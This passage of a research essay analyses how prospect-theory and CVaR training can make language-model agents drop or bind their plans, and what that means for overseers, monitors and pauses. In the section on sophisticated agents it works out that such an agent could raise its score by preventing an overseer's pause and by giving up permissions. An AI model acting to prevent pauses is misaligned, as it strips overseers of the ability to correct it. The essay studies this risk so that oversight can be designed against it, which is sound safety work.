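This objective cannot by itself produce the reversal at B. It treats each response as a single decision, with no later point at which to switch, and it averages over examples without probability weighting. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts such losses to continuous control, and its list of prospect theory's key principles also omits probability weighting.

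### Risk in whole-episode training

Agents that use tools usually learn from complete episodes. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) gives the standard objective as the expected reward over whole trajectories, where the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Popular algorithms such as GRPO then give every action in an episode the same credit, as Ding, Wan and colleagues describe in *ProAS* (2026). With a prospect-theory objective, this setup would produce a precommitted agent, but an average return gives the agent no reason to change its plan partway through.

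Adding probability weighting to a pass-or-fail task would not change which plan is best. If the return is either 0 or 1, the CPT value is w applied to the chance of success, and w always rises with that chance. The plan most likely to succeed is therefore best from every evaluation point. A conflict between evaluation points requires at least three possible returns, like the 0, 100 and 180 in the running example.

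A reference point alone doesn't make an agent's later choices conflict with its original plan either. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated buying desk, mentions a training method with a binary reward tied to a reference profit. Under such a reward, an agent slightly short of the reference near the end should take risky bets, and one slightly above it should play safe. Both choices were already part of the best plan at the start, provided the agent can see its profit so far.

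Two methods for language models do change the attitude to risk. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an exponential utility to help models explore, and this utility keeps an agent's plans consistent. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models of up to 8 billion parameters on CVaR and let the user set the risk level at run time. They compute the CVaR over responses to each prompt and average over prompts, so they score single responses rather than episodes. If a developer used such a model as an agent and applied the same risk level afresh at every turn, the agent could drop its plans, as the CVaR agents on the lava grid did.

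The closest relative of probability weighting in language-model training is the best-of-K objective. A model often gets K attempts at a hard problem, and only the best one counts. If the attempts are independent, the expected best return is

$$\int_0^\infty \Big(1-\big(1-P(R>z)\big)^K\Big)\,dz$$

which is the CPT value of a gain with linear utility and w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nobody needs to have prospect theory in mind to train on this score.

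In the running example, suppose the agent always enters and has four attempts. From A, "enter, then take the 100" scores 34.4 and "enter, then gamble" scores 33.4. If all four attempts start at B, gambling scores 168.8 and taking the 100 scores 100. The agent therefore plans to take the 100 but later prefers to gamble, which is the opposite of the usual reversal. The best mixture gambles on about 29% of visits to B when attempts start at A, and on about 96% when they start at B.

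Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that makes attempts in sequence and remembers the earlier ones. They prove that the agent needs only the state, the best earlier return and the reward so far in the current attempt, though its policy can also depend on the attempt and step number. With this information the objective satisfies a Bellman equation again, so the conflict disappears. On its last attempt, the agent at B takes the 100 if it has nothing so far, because the gamble averages 90. If it already has 100, it gambles, since it can only gain.

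### Risk preferences in language models

Language models also show attitudes to risk that nobody specified in a reward. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted several models of choice to nine language models. Prospect theory fitted eight of them best, although their choices largely tracked expected value. Loss-aversion estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below the 2.25 of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that the theory fits larger models better but that loss aversion is unstable. It found no reliable fit for two smaller models.

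Language models may also distort probabilities in the opposite direction from humans. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that all the models it tested treated likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely. The curve w(p) = p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5) distorts in this direction. With this curve and sure amounts of 2.5 at A and 80 at B, the precommitted agent enters and takes the 80, the naive agent enters and then gambles, and the sophisticated agent takes the 2.5. An observer who assumed the human curve would predict the wrong kind of reversal.

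These measurements are fragile. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that framing effects depend on how the scenario is worded. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that in gambles with only losses, a standard fit can recover only the product of loss aversion and decisiveness, so a model that chooses very consistently may look loss-averse.

It is also unclear whether answers to isolated questions predict what an agent does over many steps. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks with behaviour in three multi-round games. Preferences estimated from the questionnaires did not consistently predict play, whereas a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. The study measured preferences about fairness and the environment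 rather than risk, but the result is a reason to test agents in sequential tasks.

### Do agents keep to their plans?

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view. They counted a run as keeping the plan if it carried out every checkable step in order, even if it also took other actions. On three of the four benchmarks, between 12% and 45% of runs kept the plan, depending on the model. (The abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out the lowest result.) For plans of more than ten steps, the share on those benchmarks never exceeded about 11%. The criterion is strict, since a run fails if it skips even one checkable step.

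Coding agents show a similar pattern. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in *From Plan to Action* and describe the plan as only advisory, because the model reasons anew from its current context at each step. Some models followed the instructed order closely, while others adapted it to the difficulty of the problem. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced plan violations and improved results.

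*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) comes closest to testing time inconsistency directly, with a 20-step version of the marshmallow experiment. At each step, an agent could claim a reward of 1 and stop, or wait for a reward of 2 at the end. The agent claimed early in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, about a sixth. About 6% of these early claims came at the outset, and in the rest the agent waited first and then gave up, as a naive agent would. But a slip rate of under 1% per step would produce the same total, and the eight models were mostly small or old. The task also has no randomness, so it cannot test for probability weighting.

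None of these experiments shows that an agent dropped a plan because its ranking of gambles had changed. The agents may have forgotten the plan, found a better one or made a mistake.

### A frozen policy that replans in its context

A language-model agent could combine two of the types. Its weights don't change while it works, so any plan that whole-episode training built into them stays there. But it writes out reasoning before it acts, and may compare its options again each time. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the move an agent eventually made had an average probability of only 34% before any reasoning, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. The choice typically settled around the middle of the reasoning.

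Training such an agent on CPT returns from A would make it tend to gamble at B, but it may replan there, reasoning that a sure 100 is better than an even chance of 180. Training also affects this reasoning, because the text is part of the episode and gets credit from the same return. But it discourages replanning only weakly. An agent that replans on half its visits to B and gambles on the others scores 23.5 from A, compared with 23.7 for one that always gambles. In unfamiliar tasks, the agent's general habits of reasoning may determine what it does.

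The program around the model also affects which type of agent it resembles. Oota and colleagues tested one executor that follows a complete plan without revising it, and another that can revise the plan after each step. With the same weights and CPT scoring, the first would act like a precommitted agent and the second like a naive one, unless the second's plans allowed for its own later revisions.

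*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) asks when an agent should keep its plan after a disruption such as a cancelled flight. The theory has no probability weighting, so its agents never reverse a ranking without new information. Tewari's penalty for each changed action is relevant to B. It represents the trouble a change causes for people and other agents who rely on the plan. If making a new plan takes no resources, this penalty is the only reason to keep the old one.

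An overseer could use such a penalty as a commitment device. Suppose dropping an announced gamble at B takes 25 points off the agent's own score. Taking the 100 is then worth 75, less than the 75.7 for gambling, so the naive agent does what it announced. The sophisticated agent foresees this, announces the gamble and enters, because entering is now worth 23.7. All three types then behave alike, and none incurs the penalty. This extension of Tewari's model is untested, and it assumes that the agent takes the penalty into account.

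### What to expect from each type

The following predictions come from the arithmetic of the earlier examples. Nobody has observed them in a language-model agent trained on CPT returns.

An overseer can predict a precommitted agent by running the frozen policy many times from the start of the task and counting what it does. Scoring its options from the current state gives the wrong forecast. From B, giving up a sure 100 for a gamble with an average of 90 looks reckless. On the ledge, with a 15% risk of falling, the agent trained on CPT returns looks timid, because it accepts the sure loss even though pressing on scores better from there. A monitor that scores each state separately would flag both actions. If it blocked the gamble at B, the agent would get the naive agent's result, worth 18.6 from A, which is less than the 20 for never entering.

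A naive agent's stated plan is a poor forecast of its behaviour. At A it says it will gamble, and this honestly reports its calculation, so a check for deception would find nothing. The agent will not follow that plan, even if an overseer approves it. To predict what the agent will do, the overseer has to rerun the agent's planner in each state the agent is likely to reach.

An overseer can forecast a sophisticated agent's behaviour by working backwards from its last decision, and the agent's stated plan should be reliable. The overseer may be surprised that the agent will accept a smaller reward to restrict its later options. In the running example, it would accept a binding commitment to gamble even if this cut the prize from 180 to about 152. In practice, an agent might give up a permission or hand a later decision to a fixed script, which an overseer could mistake for a malfunction.

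This also gives the agent a reason to avoid oversight. If a pause at B would make the agent reconsider and take the 100, the pause lowers the value of entering, as judged from A, from 23.7 to 18.6. An agent that scores plans from A would therefore score higher by preventing the pause. The overseer should keep control of pauses away from the agent, even if the agent's other commitments are harmless.

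### Pauses, lost history and fine-tuning

The table gives the choice at B after an overseer intervenes there, whether or not the agent would have reached B by itself.

| Intervention at B | Precommitted | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then resume with the full history | gambles | takes the 100 | takes the 100 |
| Restart as a new episode | gambles, or takes the 100 if it learned to recognise such starts | takes the 100 | takes the 100 |
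| Remove the history | as for a restart | takes the 100 | takes the 100 |
| Fine-tune on CPT returns from B | takes the 100 | takes the 100 | takes the 100 |

A pause alone doesn't change what an agent does, because the frozen policy gives the same probabilities afterwards and the other two agents would have compared the options at B anyway. But if the overseer resumes the mixed agent with a question, such as whether it still wants to continue, the question may prompt it to compare the options when it otherwise wouldn't have. Restarting an agent can have a larger effect, because it can remove the evidence that the agent took a risk to get to B.

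Removing history from an agent's context has a larger effect when earlier rewards matter. In the two-step betting task, an agent that replans will bet again after losing 100, but it stops if the overseer's software drops the loss from its context. A precommitted policy that learned to read its total then gets an input it never saw in training, so its choice is hard to predict. A sophisticated agent may become naive, because its first choice relied on seeing the total later.

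A language-model agent can lose track of its state even when its history is not deliberately truncated. *RefactorBench* (2025) gave a language model a growing list of updates to a user's preferences, and its ability to state the current ones fell almost linearly with the number of updates. As a remedy, the paper tried adding a written summary of the state to the agent's history. For an agent with CPT or CVaR returns, such a summary should include the reward so far, the reference point or threshold, and the plan.

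Fine-tuning on mid-episode states can make the precommitted agent behave like the naive one, entering at A and then taking the 100 at B. The naive and sophisticated agents already take the 100 at B, so fine-tuning them there with the same score changes little.

The risk is greater if developers collect these states from runs that went wrong. On the ledge with a 15% risk, such fine-tuning teaches a CPT agent to press on where it used to turn back, and teaches an agent trained on CVaR over the worst 18% of outcomes to do the opposite. Practising recovery from trouble may make an agent bolder or more cautious, depending on the score. A test that also starts on the ledge would not reveal the change, so the overseer should rerun episodes from the start.

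### When the distinction matters little

When probability weighting is mild, the types rarely choose differently. In the running example, with a weighting parameter of 0.61, the agent plans to gamble and later refuses whenever the sure prize at B is between 76 and 127. With a parameter of 0.9, that range shrinks to between 89 and 98, so the prize of 100 no longer causes a reversal. Weighting may well be mild in language models whose choices largely track expected value. Short tasks also leave less room for conflict between the agent's plan and its later choices, and there is no conflict when the task has only one decision or a pass-or-fail reward.

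The argument is weaker for long tasks with rare, large payoffs, where an agent may face many such choices. Best-of-K training with a large K also strongly distorts probabilities, whatever the model's earlier attitude to risk. Even so, an overseer would currently struggle to find a reversal in an agent's logs, because in experiments by Oota and colleagues, most runs on three benchmarks departed from the declared plan for other reasons.
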